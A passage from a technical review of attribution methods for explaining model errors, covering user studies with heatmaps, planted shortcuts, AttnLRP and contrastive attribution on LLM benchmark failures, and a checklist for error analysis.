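|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Participants who did not know about the signals did not conclusively reject the faulty models, whichever type of explanation they used. Among those who did know, only the TCAV group rejected them, with a median of 2. TCAV requires someone to think of the concept first, so this group was confirming a fault rather than discovering one.

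The results are a little more favourable to attributions than the paper's conclusion suggests. Among participants who had not been warned, SmoothGrad lowered the median rating for faulty models from 4 to 3, a statistically significant effect, and left the median for sound models at 4. The maps seem to have made people more hesitant about the faulty models. But a rating of 3 is the middle of the scale and does not show that participants had identified the tag or any other cause.

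### What carries over to text

Text has an advantage over images because a single-word cue is always visible and has its own score. In the planted-token experiments, some methods ranked such a word first almost every time. An analyst who reads enough profiles might notice the word, particularly if it is out of place in the text.

Other cues in text are more like the blur. Suppose a model decides that one sentence follows from another whenever the two share most of their words. It would wrongly conclude that "the judge thanked the lawyer" follows from "the lawyer thanked the judge". A heatmap might highlight "judge", "thanked" and "lawyer", which are also the words a careful reader would need, so nothing would look wrong. Text length and grammatical structure also have no token of their own, so their influence can only appear as scores spread over ordinary words.

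Adebayo and colleagues advise practitioners to compute attributions for inputs that contain the suspected signal and for the class that the signal predicts. Error analysis meets both conditions when a cue led the model to a wrong label and the analyst explains that label. It does not meet them when the model erred because the cue was missing, as when a classifier that recognises complaints by the word "refund" misses a complaint without that word.

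*UNMASK* (2026) searches for unknown cues in text without relying on anyone to notice them. A large language model proposes surface patterns, each written as a small program that returns yes or no for a text. The patterns can in principle describe properties such as length as well as words. The system keeps the patterns that correlate with a label, then edits them out of texts to test whether the classifier's prediction changes. On sentiment data, it found no pattern that the classifier exploited.

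### Predicting what a text model will do

People who understand a model's faults should be able to predict its outputs, including the wrong ones. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) tested this with 32 undergraduates who had taken a computer science or statistics course. The students predicted a model's outputs before and after seeing explanations, so each student's first round was the control. Hase and Bansal chose inputs such that the model was wrong on half of them, so guessing the true label did not help.

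On film reviews, students averaged 62.7% accuracy without explanations. With LIME, their accuracy was 1.0 percentage point higher, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −9 to +11. On tabular data about people's incomes, LIME significantly raised accuracy, by 11.3 points from an average of 70.7%. None of the other four types of explanation clearly helped on text, although the confidence intervals are wide enough to include a useful effect.

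One review shows why a profile may not be enough. The model rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, and the students had to predict its answer after several words had changed. LIME gave a baseline of 0.91 and five words with weights of magnitude below 0.04. Three of those words were among the ones changed. Changing them turned the prediction negative, which could not be predicted from their small weights. Only 7 of 13 responses were correct after students saw LIME or another explanation.

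Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021), in *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, gave people more freedom to experiment. Their 173 crowd workers guessed whether a model would call a hotel review fake or genuine, then edited the review to lower the model's confidence. In the training phase, workers saw highlights that updated as they typed. In the test phase, they worked without highlights. A control group never saw any. These are the shares of reviews for which workers changed BERT's prediction:

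| Help during training | Training phase | Test phase |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.0% | 12.4% |
| LIME | 14.4% | 7.7% |
| Integrated Gradients | 23.6% | 13.6% |
| Word weights from a linear model that imitates BERT | 32.2% | 21.3% |
| The same weights and a list of 40 cue words | 40.6% | 31.6% |

Integrated Gradients helped workers significantly while they could see the highlights, but they had no clear advantage afterwards. The list of cue words had a lasting effect. It contained the 20 strongest words for each label, taken from a simple model trained on BERT's predictions for about 13,700 reviews. Workers therefore learned more about BERT from a summary of many predictions than from highlights on one review at a time. None of the explanations significantly improved workers' guesses about BERT's output, which were right only 57.1% of the time in the control group.

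The most favourable result for attributions comes from a model with a hidden rule. In *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations*, González, Rogers and Søgaard (2021) trained a BERT question-answering model to pick the first occurrence of the question's last word in the passage, instead of the right answer. Across all conditions, 123 crowd workers tried to predict the answers of either this model or a normal one. Without highlights, they correctly predicted 16% of the faulty model's answers. With the top ten tokens highlighted, they predicted 58% using Integrated Gradients and 69% using the plain gradient.

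Workers saw the model's actual answer after every question, yet those without highlights never worked out the rule. They gave the correct answer to the question 48% of the time, as if the model were working properly. The highlights clearly made the workers who saw them give up that assumption. It is less clear whether those workers discovered the rule, because the highlights were on the same passage and could have led them straight to the model's answer. Hase and Bansal avoided this problem by not showing explanations for the test inputs. Asking workers to state the rule would have been closer to an error analyst's task.

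Some recent studies replace the human participants with a language model. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) put attributions into words and found that naming the most influential sentence helped a language-model judge predict answers more than adding token-level evidence did. But *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that language models in this role can predict answers without using the explanations, so their success may not show what a person would learn.

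### Recognising and explaining errors

Explanations have been better at helping people detect wrong answers than at helping them find the causes. In *Human Evaluation of Spoken vs. Visual Explanations for Open-Domain QA*, González, Bansal and colleagues (2020) asked crowd workers, 75 in each of seven conditions, to accept or reject answers to factual questions. Half the answers were wrong. Workers made the right decision 57.2% of the time when they heard only the answer and 68.1% when they also heard the system's confidence. Adding a sentence of evidence from Wikipedia raised this to 75.6%, and workers who read a whole passage on screen reached 77.6%.

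These explanations were retrieved passages, not token attributions. The researchers suggest that the passages helped because they gave people new information, whereas highlights on a film review only mark words the reader can already see. A later reanalysis of other experiments, *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025), is consistent with this. Explanations added almost nothing to people's unaided performance on sentiment, but heatmaps offered a moderate amount of useful information for detecting deceptive texts, which people find difficult.

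Even with the best explanation, workers accepted 30% of the wrong answers. In 60 to 65% of these mistakes, the evidence sounded plausible but did not answer the question. In another 30 to 35%, the evidence shared words with the question. For example, when asked how many teams play in baseball's National League, the system answered 30 and cited a sentence that gave 30 as the total for the National and American Leagues, with 15 in each. Many workers made the same mistake as the model and accepted the answer.

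Shen and Huang (2020), in *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?*, tested a task closer to diagnosis, but with images. In two experiments, they told a total of 150 crowd workers that a classifier had mislabelled an image and asked them to pick the wrong label it had given from five options. In the first experiment, workers were right 73% of the time with attribution maps and 81% without them. In the second, where separate groups saw the same images with or without maps, the figures were 63% and 73%.

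In the second experiment, the maps did the most harm on the 18 images where a diagnosis would have been most useful. In these images, the classifier had probably relied on the surroundings, such as a bathroom that made it predict "shower curtain". Workers correctly guessed 41% of these labels with maps and 59% without. The maps seemed to help slightly when the classifier had used only part of an object or the wrong object, but those differences were not significant. Workers saw five maps at once, so a single good map might have worked better.

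Accurate highlights do not guarantee an improvement either. *QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) tested highlights with 42 professional translators. These highlights were not attributions but marks on likely errors in machine translations. How much they helped depended on the subject, the language and the translator's speed, and highlights made by people differed only modestly in effect from automatic ones.

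### Debugging with summaries of many texts

*FIND* (Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni, 2020) let people repair text classifiers without first telling them what was wrong. The classifiers were small convolutional networks with 30 internal features, each of which responds to certain short phrases. The researchers used layer-wise relevance propagation to collect each feature's phrases into a word cloud. Ten crowd workers looked at each cloud and chose the class it fitted. If the majority disagreed with how the model used the feature, the researchers switched it off and retrained the final layer. They then compared the retrained model with the original.

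This worked well for a classifier that separated Christian from atheist newsgroup posts. Many of its features for atheism responded to names such as "Keith" and "Schneider", which happened to appear in those posts. Based on the workers' choices, the researchers switched off about 14 of the 30 features. The F1 score fell slightly on newsgroup posts, from 0.853 to 0.828, but rose from 0.731 to 0.799 on religious and atheist websites. Switching off the same number of features at random would show how much of this gain came from the workers' judgement.

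The results for gender bias were mixed, even though the instructions warned workers not to treat gender words as evidence for a class. In a classifier that distinguished surgeons from nurses, the gap between genders in false positives fell from 0.250 to 0.163, and the gap in false negatives from 0.338 to 0.149. Gender bias increased in a classifier for abusive language. Many of its features combined abuse with gender, as in "these girls are terrible", and workers had reasonably judged such phrases to be abusive. When one person switched off every feature that involved a gender word, the bias mostly fell, but this also lowered F1 by 4%.

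Word clouds and lists of cue words have an advantage over single heatmaps, because a name that looks harmless in one post looks suspicious when it dominates a feature. *What's the Difference?* (2025) reports a similar benefit from summaries that are not attributions. Its participants looked for unknown differences between two groups of language-model outputs, and a list of token patterns significantly increased the share of real differences they found. Their rate of reporting false differences fell only slightly.

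Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure would take much more work on larger models. BERT has 768 features before its final layer, and one feature can respond to both useful and harmful patterns.

### How heatmaps can confirm a prior belief

An analyst who reads heatmaps freely can find support for a belief even when the attributions contain no evidence for it. Suppose the analyst thinks that actors' names mislead a sentiment model, but the model ignores names and the attribution method ranks them at random. If each review has 20 tokens and the heatmap highlights five, a name has a one-in-four chance of being highlighted. Among 40 errors that each contain one name, about ten heatmaps will seem to confirm the belief, which is more than the two or three needed to illustrate a paper.

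Having no particular belief in advance offers little protection. If any of five tokens in a review would make a believable explanation, the chance that five randomly highlighted tokens include at least one of them is

$$1 - \binom{15}{5}\Big/\binom{20}{5} = 1 - \frac{3003}{15504} \approx 0.81$$

The analyst can therefore give a plausible explanation for most errors. Choosing "representative" cases after looking at the heatmaps makes this problem worse, because the cases that seem most representative are likely to be the ones that fit the explanation.

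Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. Time pressure strengthens it, and an analyst with hundreds of errors to read may well hurry. In a second experiment, González, Rogers and Søgaard showed 48 people highlights from two reading-comprehension models and asked which model would perform better. When one model was normal and the other followed the hidden rule, people chose correctly 95% of the time with Integrated Gradients and 89% with the plain gradient.

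When they compared the normal model with a smaller one whose F1 score was about 20 points lower, accuracy was still 85% with the plain gradient but fell to 52%, about chance, with Integrated Gradients. Half of the comments on the Integrated Gradients highlights called the words irrelevant. The researchers point out that these highlights may still have been the more faithful ones.

Readers can also misjudge the scores. *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (Schuff, 2022) found that features of the text and the display distorted how laypeople read word heatmaps in English and German. Bar charts, or heatmaps with colours adjusted for the expected misreading, reduced some of this distortion. But readers who perceive every score correctly can still be misled if the scores are uninformative. In an image study with 242 participants, *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) found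 that uninformative explanations made people worse at predicting a classifier's decisions than they were with no explanation.

People often misjudge whether an explanation has helped them. In Hase and Bansal's study, students gave LIME the highest average rating of the five methods on film reviews, 4.78 out of 7, although it barely changed how accurately they predicted the model's output. Across the text examples, the researchers found no evidence that people predicted the output better when they rated an explanation more highly.

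## Do attributions explain the failures of large language models?

Most of the models in the experiments above choose between a few labels, but a large language model writes its answer one token at a time. Its failure may be a sentence that breaks an instruction, a program that doesn't run or a wrong digit in a calculation. Attribution methods still work on such models, but the analyst first has to decide which output token to explain and what to compare it with.

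### What changes when a model writes text

Every token a model writes is a separate output, so an answer of 300 tokens has 300 attribution profiles. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, warn that noise can accumulate over these steps. If an answer went wrong at one token, the average of all 300 profiles would mostly reflect text that was fine.

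There is also no single correct label. At each step, the model chooses from tens of thousands of tokens, several of which might continue a good answer. The choice depends on grammar, topic and instructions at once, and an ordinary attribution profile mixes the evidence for all three.

Inputs can also be very long. In one benchmark discussed below, they average 12,374 tokens, so leave-one-out occlusion would take 12,375 runs of the model to explain one output token. Gradient methods need far fewer runs, but outsiders can't compute the gradients of a closed model. The studies below all use open models.

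### Contrastive attribution

Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, propose explaining why a model wrote one token instead of another. Let $\ell_t$ be the logit of the token the model wrote and $\ell_c$ the logit of an alternative. The analyst then explains the difference

$$\Delta\ell(x) = \ell_t(x) - \ell_c(x)$$

Any of the usual methods can do this. With occlusion, the score of token $i$ becomes

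$$a_i = \big[\ell_t(x) - \ell_t(x_{\setminus i})\big] - \big[\ell_c(x) - \ell_c(x_{\setminus i})\big]$$

GPT-2 completes "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". Ordinary gradient × input usually gives the highest score to the last word, "from", which requires a verb ending in "-ing". But "from" supports "crying" just as well. Suppose that deleting "from" lowers both logits by 4, while deleting "dog" lowers "barking" by 2.5 and "crying" by 0.5. The contrastive scores, which measure how much each word widens the gap between the two logits, are then 0 for "from" and 2 for "dog". Yin and Neubig found that "dog" favoured "barking" over "crying", while "stop" favoured "barking" over "walking". The explanation therefore depends on the alternative, and an analyst who picks an unsuitable one explains a different choice from the one they meant to study.

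They tested the idea on pairs of sentences in which grammar determines the right word. For instance, in "Many teenagers were helping themselves", "teenagers" rules out "herself". Ordinary attributions did not always find the decisive word better than random scores, but contrastive ones did in most cases. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) applies the same logit difference to a method that splits the logit into contributions from each token. These tests assume that the model relies on the grammatically decisive word, so they partly measure plausibility.

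A user study is more relevant to errors. Ten graduate students in machine learning saw a text and two possible next words and guessed which one GPT-2 preferred. GPT-2 was wrong in half the cases.

| Explanation | Correct guesses, all cases | Correct guesses when GPT-2 was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4% | 48.3% |
| Gradient × input | 64.0% | 49.8% |
| Contrastive gradient × input | 65.6% | 52.3% |
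| Occlusion | 63.1% | 47.3% |
| Contrastive occlusion | 64.6% | 52.3% |

The contrastive versions were significantly better overall. But when GPT-2 was wrong, students who saw them were right only 52.3% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Each figure in the last column is based on about 400 guesses, so the four-point gain over no explanation could be due to chance.

Yin and Neubig also used contrastive profiles to look for causes of errors. When GPT-2 wrote a pronoun of the wrong gender, the text often contained a gender-neutral name or words of the opposite gender that had influenced the choice. They did not test this by changing the names.

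### Layer-wise relevance propagation and AttnLRP

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the output score and distributes it backwards through the network, one layer at a time, until every input token has a share. Suppose that unit $j$ has computed a weighted sum $z_j = \sum_i w_{ji}x_i$ and holds relevance $R_j$. Each of its inputs gets a share in proportion to its contribution to that sum:

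$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{w_{ji}\,x_i}{z_j + \varepsilon}\,R_j$$

The small number $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. The total relevance should stay the same from layer to layer, a property called conservation.

Transformers also contain operations that are not weighted sums. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), early versions of LRP for transformers used its rules only inside the attention blocks and skipped the rest. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, derive a rule for each operation:

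- When the model multiplies two quantities, as attention does repeatedly, each gets half of the relevance.
- For the softmax that produces the attention weights, the method uses a linear approximation. Some relevance goes to a constant term, because softmax gives nonzero weights even when all its inputs are zero.
- For normalization, which rescales a layer's values, the method treats the scale as fixed and passes the relevance on unchanged.

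These rules are easy to follow in the classifier that misreads "not just bad, a disgrace". It adds −2 to the score for "bad" and 3 when "not" and "bad" appear together. LRP splits the 3 equally, so "not" gets 1.5 and "bad" gets −2 + 1.5 = −0.5. These are also the Shapley values, but in a large network the two methods generally give different results.

AttnLRP needs about as much computation as one forward and one backward pass, regardless of input length, so it is practical for long prompts.

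### How faithful is AttnLRP?

Achtibat and colleagues replaced tokens in Llama 2's input with a baseline value, once starting with the most relevant tokens and once with the least relevant. A faithful method should produce a large gap between the two resulting curves:

| Method | Film reviews | Next word in Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | −0.01 | −0.07 |
| Gradient × input | 0.12 | 0.18 |
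| Integrated Gradients | 1.23 | 4.05 |
| CP-LRP | 1.72 | 7.85 |
| AttnLRP | 2.50 | 10.93 |

CP-LRP is an earlier variant that treats the attention weights as constants. AttnLRP did best on both tasks, while gradient × input was close to random. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) also ranks LRP above Integrated Gradients, gradient × input and a random baseline, but for models of gene activity rather than text.

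A test by another group gave AttnLRP a less favourable result. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the scores can depend on how engineers wrote the network. For example, the product 2 × 3 × 4 is 24 in any order, but LRP gives the three inputs scores of 6, 6 and 12 if the network multiplies the first two numbers first, and 12, 6 and 6 if it multiplies the last two first. The function is the same, so the difference does not show which input mattered more.

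You et al. also compared the scores with occlusion on BERT. For short film reviews, the correlation was 0.22 for AttnLRP, 0.52 for CP-LRP and −0.05 for Integrated Gradients. For long reviews, it was 0.25 for AttnLRP and 0.26 for CP-LRP. These low correlations mean that an analyst can't read an AttnLRP score as the effect of deleting that token. Occlusion is also an imperfect reference. When the researchers deleted tokens from the long reviews in order of importance, AttnLRP scored 6.36 and occlusion only 3.14.

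*Revisiting LRP* points out another gap in LRP methods for transformers, which had left out the part of the model that represents token positions. This omission could matter for errors that depend on word order.

The ranking of methods also depends on the test. Huang and Chan examined tests that keep each token with a probability equal to its attribution score. A method whose scores average 0.6 keeps about three times as many tokens as one whose scores average 0.2, so it may look better merely because the model receives more text. They rescaled the scores so that every method kept the same expected share of tokens. On Llama and Mistral models, their gradient-based method did well at finding tokens whose removal changed the output, but no method was consistently best at finding tokens sufficient to preserve it.

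### Failures on four benchmarks

Tan, Zhang and colleagues combined contrastive attribution with AttnLRP in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* to study failures on four standard benchmarks. They collected 926 failures, from a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters on GAIA2 and from one with 0.6 billion on the others. Each failure went through these steps:

1. Four large language models independently named the first token at which the answer went wrong. If at least two agreed, a person checked their choice.
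2. The researchers looked through the failing model's ten most likely tokens at that point for one that would put the answer back on track, and took the highest-ranked. If there was none, they tried the top ten of a larger Qwen3 model and then chose a token by hand.
3. They kept the case only if the answer really did recover with the alternative, and if the wrong token's logit was more than 1 higher. This means the model considered the wrong token at least 2.7 times as likely.
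4. They computed a heatmap of the logit difference. Positive scores mark tokens that favoured the wrong token, and negative scores mark tokens that favoured the alternative.

The language models located the first error fairly reliably, but not exactly. On the three benchmarks with published figures, at least two of the models placed it within three tokens of each other in 87% to 89% of cases, but chose the same token in only 56% to 74%. The exact token matters because an attribution profile for a neighbouring token explains a different decision.

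Most failures did not pass the filter:

| Benchmark | Task | Failures | Passed | Cases implied | Cases in the appendix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following instructions | 265 | 20.8% | 55 | 21 |
| GAIA2 | Multi-step tasks with simulated apps | 300 | 17.0% | 51 | Not included |
| MATH | Mathematics problems | 91 | 40.7% | 37 | 17 |
| EvalPlus | Writing code | 270 | 19.6% | 53 | 19 |

The percentages correspond to about 196 cases, including 145 from the three benchmarks covered in an appendix. However, the appendix has only 57 cases, which it describes as all the clean failures from those benchmarks. It may cover only a first batch. For EvalPlus, two rounds of annotation had 19 and 34 cases, and their total of 53 matches the percentages.

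The researchers excluded about two-thirds of the failures on IFEval and GAIA2 because they found no alternative token that met their criterion. The remaining failures were ones that changing a single token can repair, such as an unwanted comma. A failure would probably not meet this criterion if the model misunderstood the task from the start or lacked the ability to do it. The results therefore describe about a fifth of the failures, probably those best suited to token attribution.

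### What the heatmaps showed

In one IFEval case, a user asked for a Japan travel itinerary in a Shakespearean style without commas. Qwen3-0.6B began "In the land of thy golden halls" and then wrote a comma. The researchers compared the comma with "and". In Qwen3-0.6B's heatmap, the word "commas" did not get a negative score, so the instruction did not seem to push the model away from the comma. In the 4-billion-parameter model, the same word had a clearly negative score.

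Tan and colleagues classify this as a failure to give enough weight to a relevant token. But if "commas" had a positive score, the instruction may instead have made the model more likely to write a comma. To test this, the analyst could replace "commas" with "digits" and rerun the model up to the same point. If the comma's lead over "and" shrank, the word "commas" had made the error more likely, and if the lead stayed the same, the word had no effect.

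Two of the researchers read the heatmaps and sorted the failures by whether they could see a cause. They found one for most failures on IFEval, GAIA2 and EvalPlus, but a substantial share of the MATH failures remained unexplained. In the first round of annotation, they counted 18 of 21 IFEval failures, 12 of 19 EvalPlus failures and 5 of 16 MATH failures as explained.

One of the unexplained failures suggests why arithmetic errors are hard to explain with attributions. The model had to continue "(1.0175)^20 ≈ 1.4" and wrote 0, although the next digit is 1. It had all the numbers it needed, so the fault probably lay in the calculation inside the network. Even perfectly faithful scores for the input tokens would not reveal a fault there.

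Where the researchers did find a cause, they most often concluded that the model had given too little weight to relevant tokens. In a check on 20 IFEval cases, this explained 70% of them, too much weight on irrelevant tokens explained 5%, and both together explained 25%. In a coding example of too much weight, the model wrote "range(a" instead of "range(min". The earlier "(a" in the function's definition had a high score, so the model may have copied it.

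### Attribution graphs

If the heatmap suggested no cause for a failure, Tan and colleagues built an attribution graph. Each node represents one token position at one layer of the model and has a share of the relevance. Each edge shows how much relevance passes between two nodes. They then removed weak nodes and edges.

One graph concerns a user who asked Qwen3-0.6B to repeat a request word for word and then suggest names for a tonic in double angle brackets. After the request, the prompt continued with "First repeat the request above". The model repeated the request correctly but then wrote "First" instead of opening the brackets. In the graph, the relevance of the brackets rose from 6.72 to 14.0 at layer 16 and overtook that of "First". But "First" then made large contributions at layers 18, 20 and 23 and finished ahead.

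This describes where the wrong token gained its lead, but not why. The large positive score for "First" in the prompt, visible in the heatmap, was arguably already a useful clue. The model may have continued copying the prompt after the request ended. An analyst could test this by replacing "First" in the prompt with "Now" and checking whether the model writes "Now".

Eidt and Feldhus built their graphs with a transcoder, an additional network that they trained to describe the activity inside OLMo-2 7B with a small number of features. They tested the graphs by intervening in the model. Switching off the features and paths in a graph changed the output probability much more than switching off random ones. They ran this test on example prompts, not on failures. Tan and colleagues avoided transcoders because these must be trained separately for each model and usually work only with short prompts.

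The researchers also could not use graphs to sort the failures into clear types. They took the 23 failures that the heatmaps had not explained and grouped them first by how relevance built up over the layers, then again by where it came from. The two groupings agreed no better than chance.

### How strong is the evidence?

The explanations depend heavily on the annotators' judgement. To say that a model gave "commas" too little weight, someone must decide how much weight the word should have had, which AttnLRP does not specify. Before the two annotators discussed their definitions, they assigned the same failure pattern in 39% of the IFEval cases, 40% of the MATH cases and 58% of the EvalPlus cases. Afterwards they agreed on 83% of a sample of only 24 cases, all from EvalPlus. They may have learned to apply the same definitions without finding the true causes.

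Tan and colleagues also did not examine heatmaps for correct outputs in the same way. If instruction words also get low scores when Qwen3-0.6B follows the instructions, low scores are normal for this model and do not explain its errors. They could have checked this by collecting prompts where the model obeyed the same "no commas" instruction and asking annotators to read both sets of heatmaps without knowing which were failures.

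The most direct test was to mask tokens in 60 failures, starting with the highest-scoring one, until the wrong token was no longer the model's first choice. This took an average of 1.7 tokens with AttnLRP, 2.0 with CP-LRP and 3.7 with the plain gradient. Masking by gradient score failed in 3.3% of cases, while the other two methods always succeeded. The result suggests that AttnLRP finds tokens that matter to the error, with the usual caveat that masked texts are unlike the training data. But a failure counted as fixed even if the model's new first choice was also wrong.

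They also included no random ranking, so it is unclear how impressive 1.7 tokens is. The plain gradient is not a demanding comparison. Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, tested several methods on Llama-3.1-8B by removing the most important tokens and by keeping only those. Higher totals are better:

| Ranking | Factual statements | Questions about a passage | Film reviews |
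|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 8.56 | 1.75 | 1.49 |
| Plain gradient | 10.80 | −3.27 | 0.06 |
| Integrated Gradients | 14.57 | 61.61 | 11.12 |
| Average attention | 19.21 | 72.40 | 11.53 |
| Layer-wise Target Propagation | 28.09 | 74.78 | 30.17 |

The plain gradient was slightly better than random on one task and worse on the other two. If the same holds for the Qwen3 failures, a random ranking would also need around four tokens, and AttnLRP would need fewer than half as many. That would be a real advantage, but masking a few random tokens would still fix many errors.

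### Larger models and later stages of training

Tan and colleagues tested 1.7- and 4-billion-parameter versions of the model on the IFEval prompts that the 0.6-billion-parameter version had failed, which is the closest thing to a control in their study. The larger models corrected most of the errors, and their relevance scores were more negative. The change was clearest for the words of the instruction, whose total score went from zero or slightly positive in the smallest model to clearly negative. In the cases that stayed wrong, the scores hardly changed with model size.

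Tan and colleagues conclude that larger models improve for the right reasons. However, LRP distributes the logit difference among the tokens. When a larger model prefers the correct token, this difference is negative, so some scores must become more negative. The scores don't sum exactly to the difference, because AttnLRP loses some relevance and the researchers left out special tokens, but much of the overall shift just reflects that the model now gets the answer right. The change in the instruction's share is more informative, since the shift could have appeared elsewhere in the text.

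The choice of cases also favours the larger models. Every case was one the smallest model got wrong, so other models would probably do better on average. Some of the alternative tokens also came from a larger model's predictions.

The same problems affect their study of training. They took errors that Olmo-3-7B-Think made after 1,000 steps of fine-tuning and followed them through later checkpoints. The logit differences fell steadily, and relevance changed most between steps 1,000 and 2,000. The scores of the task description and of the answer written so far changed most, while those of the instruction fell more gradually. The researchers could have tested whether the shift was specific to corrected errors by also following prompts that the model had answered correctly from the start.

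### Retrieved documents, invented facts and reasoning

Some failures involve a document the model should have used. AttnLRP can locate the relevant part of a passage when the model answers correctly. Achtibat and colleagues asked the open model Mixtral 8x7b questions about short passages. The token with the highest AttnLRP score was inside the marked answer in 96% of cases, compared with 68% for Integrated Gradients and 3% for random scores.

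They included only questions that the model answered correctly. When a model invents a fact, the document may contain no passage that led to it. Low scores across the whole document could mean that the model relied on its training or that the method missed the document's influence. Running the model again without the document would help to distinguish these possibilities. If the model still gives the same invented fact, it did not need the document to produce it.

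According to Tan and colleagues, interpretability research on invented facts has mostly used short prompts or fixed sentence templates. They also say that most recent work on reasoning failures concentrates on the reasoning text and does not connect it to errors on ordinary benchmarks. They switched off the models' reasoning mode on every benchmark except GAIA2, so their own study largely avoids written reasoning. When they turned it on for 21 IFEval cases, 16 kept the same annotations, four had a different pair of tokens to explain, and one never finished generating.

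Written reasoning also makes it harder to trace an error back to the prompt, as in Ye and colleagues' experiment. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that their method looks for a single wrong token and does not handle errors that build up over several steps. They suggest that future work explain whole phrases or steps.

### Models behind a commercial interface

An analyst who can't compute gradients can still use contrastive occlusion if the interface returns the log-probabilities of both tokens. A token's log-probability is its logit minus a term that is the same for every token in the vocabulary. That term cancels in the subtraction:

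$$\log p_t - \log p_c = \ell_t - \ell_c$$

The analyst therefore gets exactly the logit difference that Yin and Neubig explain. The interface must also let the analyst specify how the answer begins, because otherwise the model may write something else before it reaches the point of the error.

If the interface returns only text, the analyst can run each version of the prompt many times and count how often the error appears. With 100 runs per version, a fall from 80% to 60% is about three times the standard error, so it is unlikely to be chance. Removing one token at a time from a 54-token prompt, the average length for IFEval, would take 5,500 runs, including 100 of the full prompt. For a GAIA2 input of average length, it would take more than 1.2 million. Removing 50 larger sections one at a time would take 5,100 runs and show which section contributed to the error. The analyst could then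 test the individual sentences in that section.

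## What should be checked before an error analysis relies on attributions?

The necessary checks depend on how analysts use the attributions. If they read heatmaps only to get ideas, they can test those ideas in other ways and need to know little about the attribution method. But if they want to report that a cue caused 40% of the errors and haven't edited each input to confirm it, they need evidence that the attribution scores are accurate for this model.

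### Hypotheses or evidence?

The more cautious view is that attributions can only suggest hypotheses. Leavitt and Morcos (2020) come close to this view in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, which argues that interpretability researchers rely too much on intuitions from striking examples. In their account, an interpretability method can provide a hypothesis for other methods to test instead of testing one itself. This is a low standard for an attribution method, since a wrong hypothesis wastes only the time it takes to reject it. But the analyst has to test every hypothesis before reporting it, and the heatmaps have to suggest good ones often enough to be worth reading.

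Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, go further and argue that interpretability could itself become a way of evaluating models if its claims were falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. A claim is falsifiable if some observation could show it to be wrong, reproducible if the finding recurs across runs and altered inputs, and predictive if it helps anticipate which inputs will cause failures. The researchers say that current methods often fall short of these standards, and they focus more on features inside a model than on token scores.

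Under the stronger view, an analyst could use scores from a validated attribution method as evidence about errors that nobody has tested with edits. This would be useful when there are thousands of errors or good edits are hard to write. The method has to be validated on the same architecture, settings and kind of fault, because methods that found one planted shortcut often missed another.

The table lists the checks in order. An analyst who treats attributions only as a source of hypotheses can skip several of them.

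| Step | Needed if attributions only suggest hypotheses? | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Write down the claim and what would refute it | Yes | Published guidance |
| 2. Fix the method, its settings and k | No | Published guidance on reporting them; fixing them in advance is inferred |
| 3. Test the method on a planted fault | No | Published protocol for comparing methods |
| 4. Measure false alarms on a clean model | No | Published measure for images; inferred for text |
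| 5. Repeat with other seeds and a second method | No | Published guidance in part |
| 6. Compare errors with matched correct cases | Yes, at least their error rates | Established in error analysis; inferred for heatmaps |
| 7. Have readers label heatmaps blind | No | Inferred |
| 8. Confirm the cause by edits on new data | Yes | Edits are established; control edits are less common |
| 9. Compare with an analysis without attributions | Only to justify the effort | Inferred |

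"Inferred" means that the step follows from the evidence on how attributions fail, not from an existing protocol for error analysis. In July 2026, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* proposed a ten-item checklist for studies that report attributions. It is the most relevant recent guidance, but it is not an agreed standard. Several of its items correspond to steps 2 to 5, but none covers comparing errors with correct outputs.

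### Before looking at the heatmaps

**Write down the claim.** "The model relies too much on identity terms" is hard to refute because it doesn't say how much is too much. Leavitt and Morcos show how to strengthen a vague hypothesis in stages, using an example about single neurons. The same stages work for a classifier that wrongly flags harmless comments as toxic:

- **Very weak:** Identity terms are behind the false positives.
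- **Weak:** Identity terms are among the top tokens in false positives. This could be true even if they caused no errors.
- **Better:** Replacing the identity term corrects false positives.
- **Strong:** Replacing the identity term corrects at least 15 percentage points more false positives than replacing another word in the same comment.

The terms in the claim need exact definitions too. Wu and colleagues gave experts the same description of an error type from a published analysis and asked them to reproduce the group. Their groups contained between 13.8% and 45.2% of all errors. For the toxicity classifier, the analyst should list the words that count as identity terms.

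The analyst should also write down rival explanations. Lee and colleagues imagine a model that translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish and makes the doctor male. If all the doctors in the training data are men and all the men are doctors, a neuron that responds to "doctor" looks the same as one that responds to "male". Only sentences about doctors who aren't men, or men who aren't doctors, can show which it is. Similarly, comments with identity terms may often be about politics, so the classifier could be responding to the topic instead of the term.

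**The analyst should choose the method, settings and k before seeing the results.** Choosing afterwards makes a chance finding more likely. For example, four methods, two outputs to explain and three values of k allow 24 possible analyses. If each had a 5% chance of a false positive and they were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be $1 - 0.95^{24}$, or 71%. The real figure is lower because the analyses are related.

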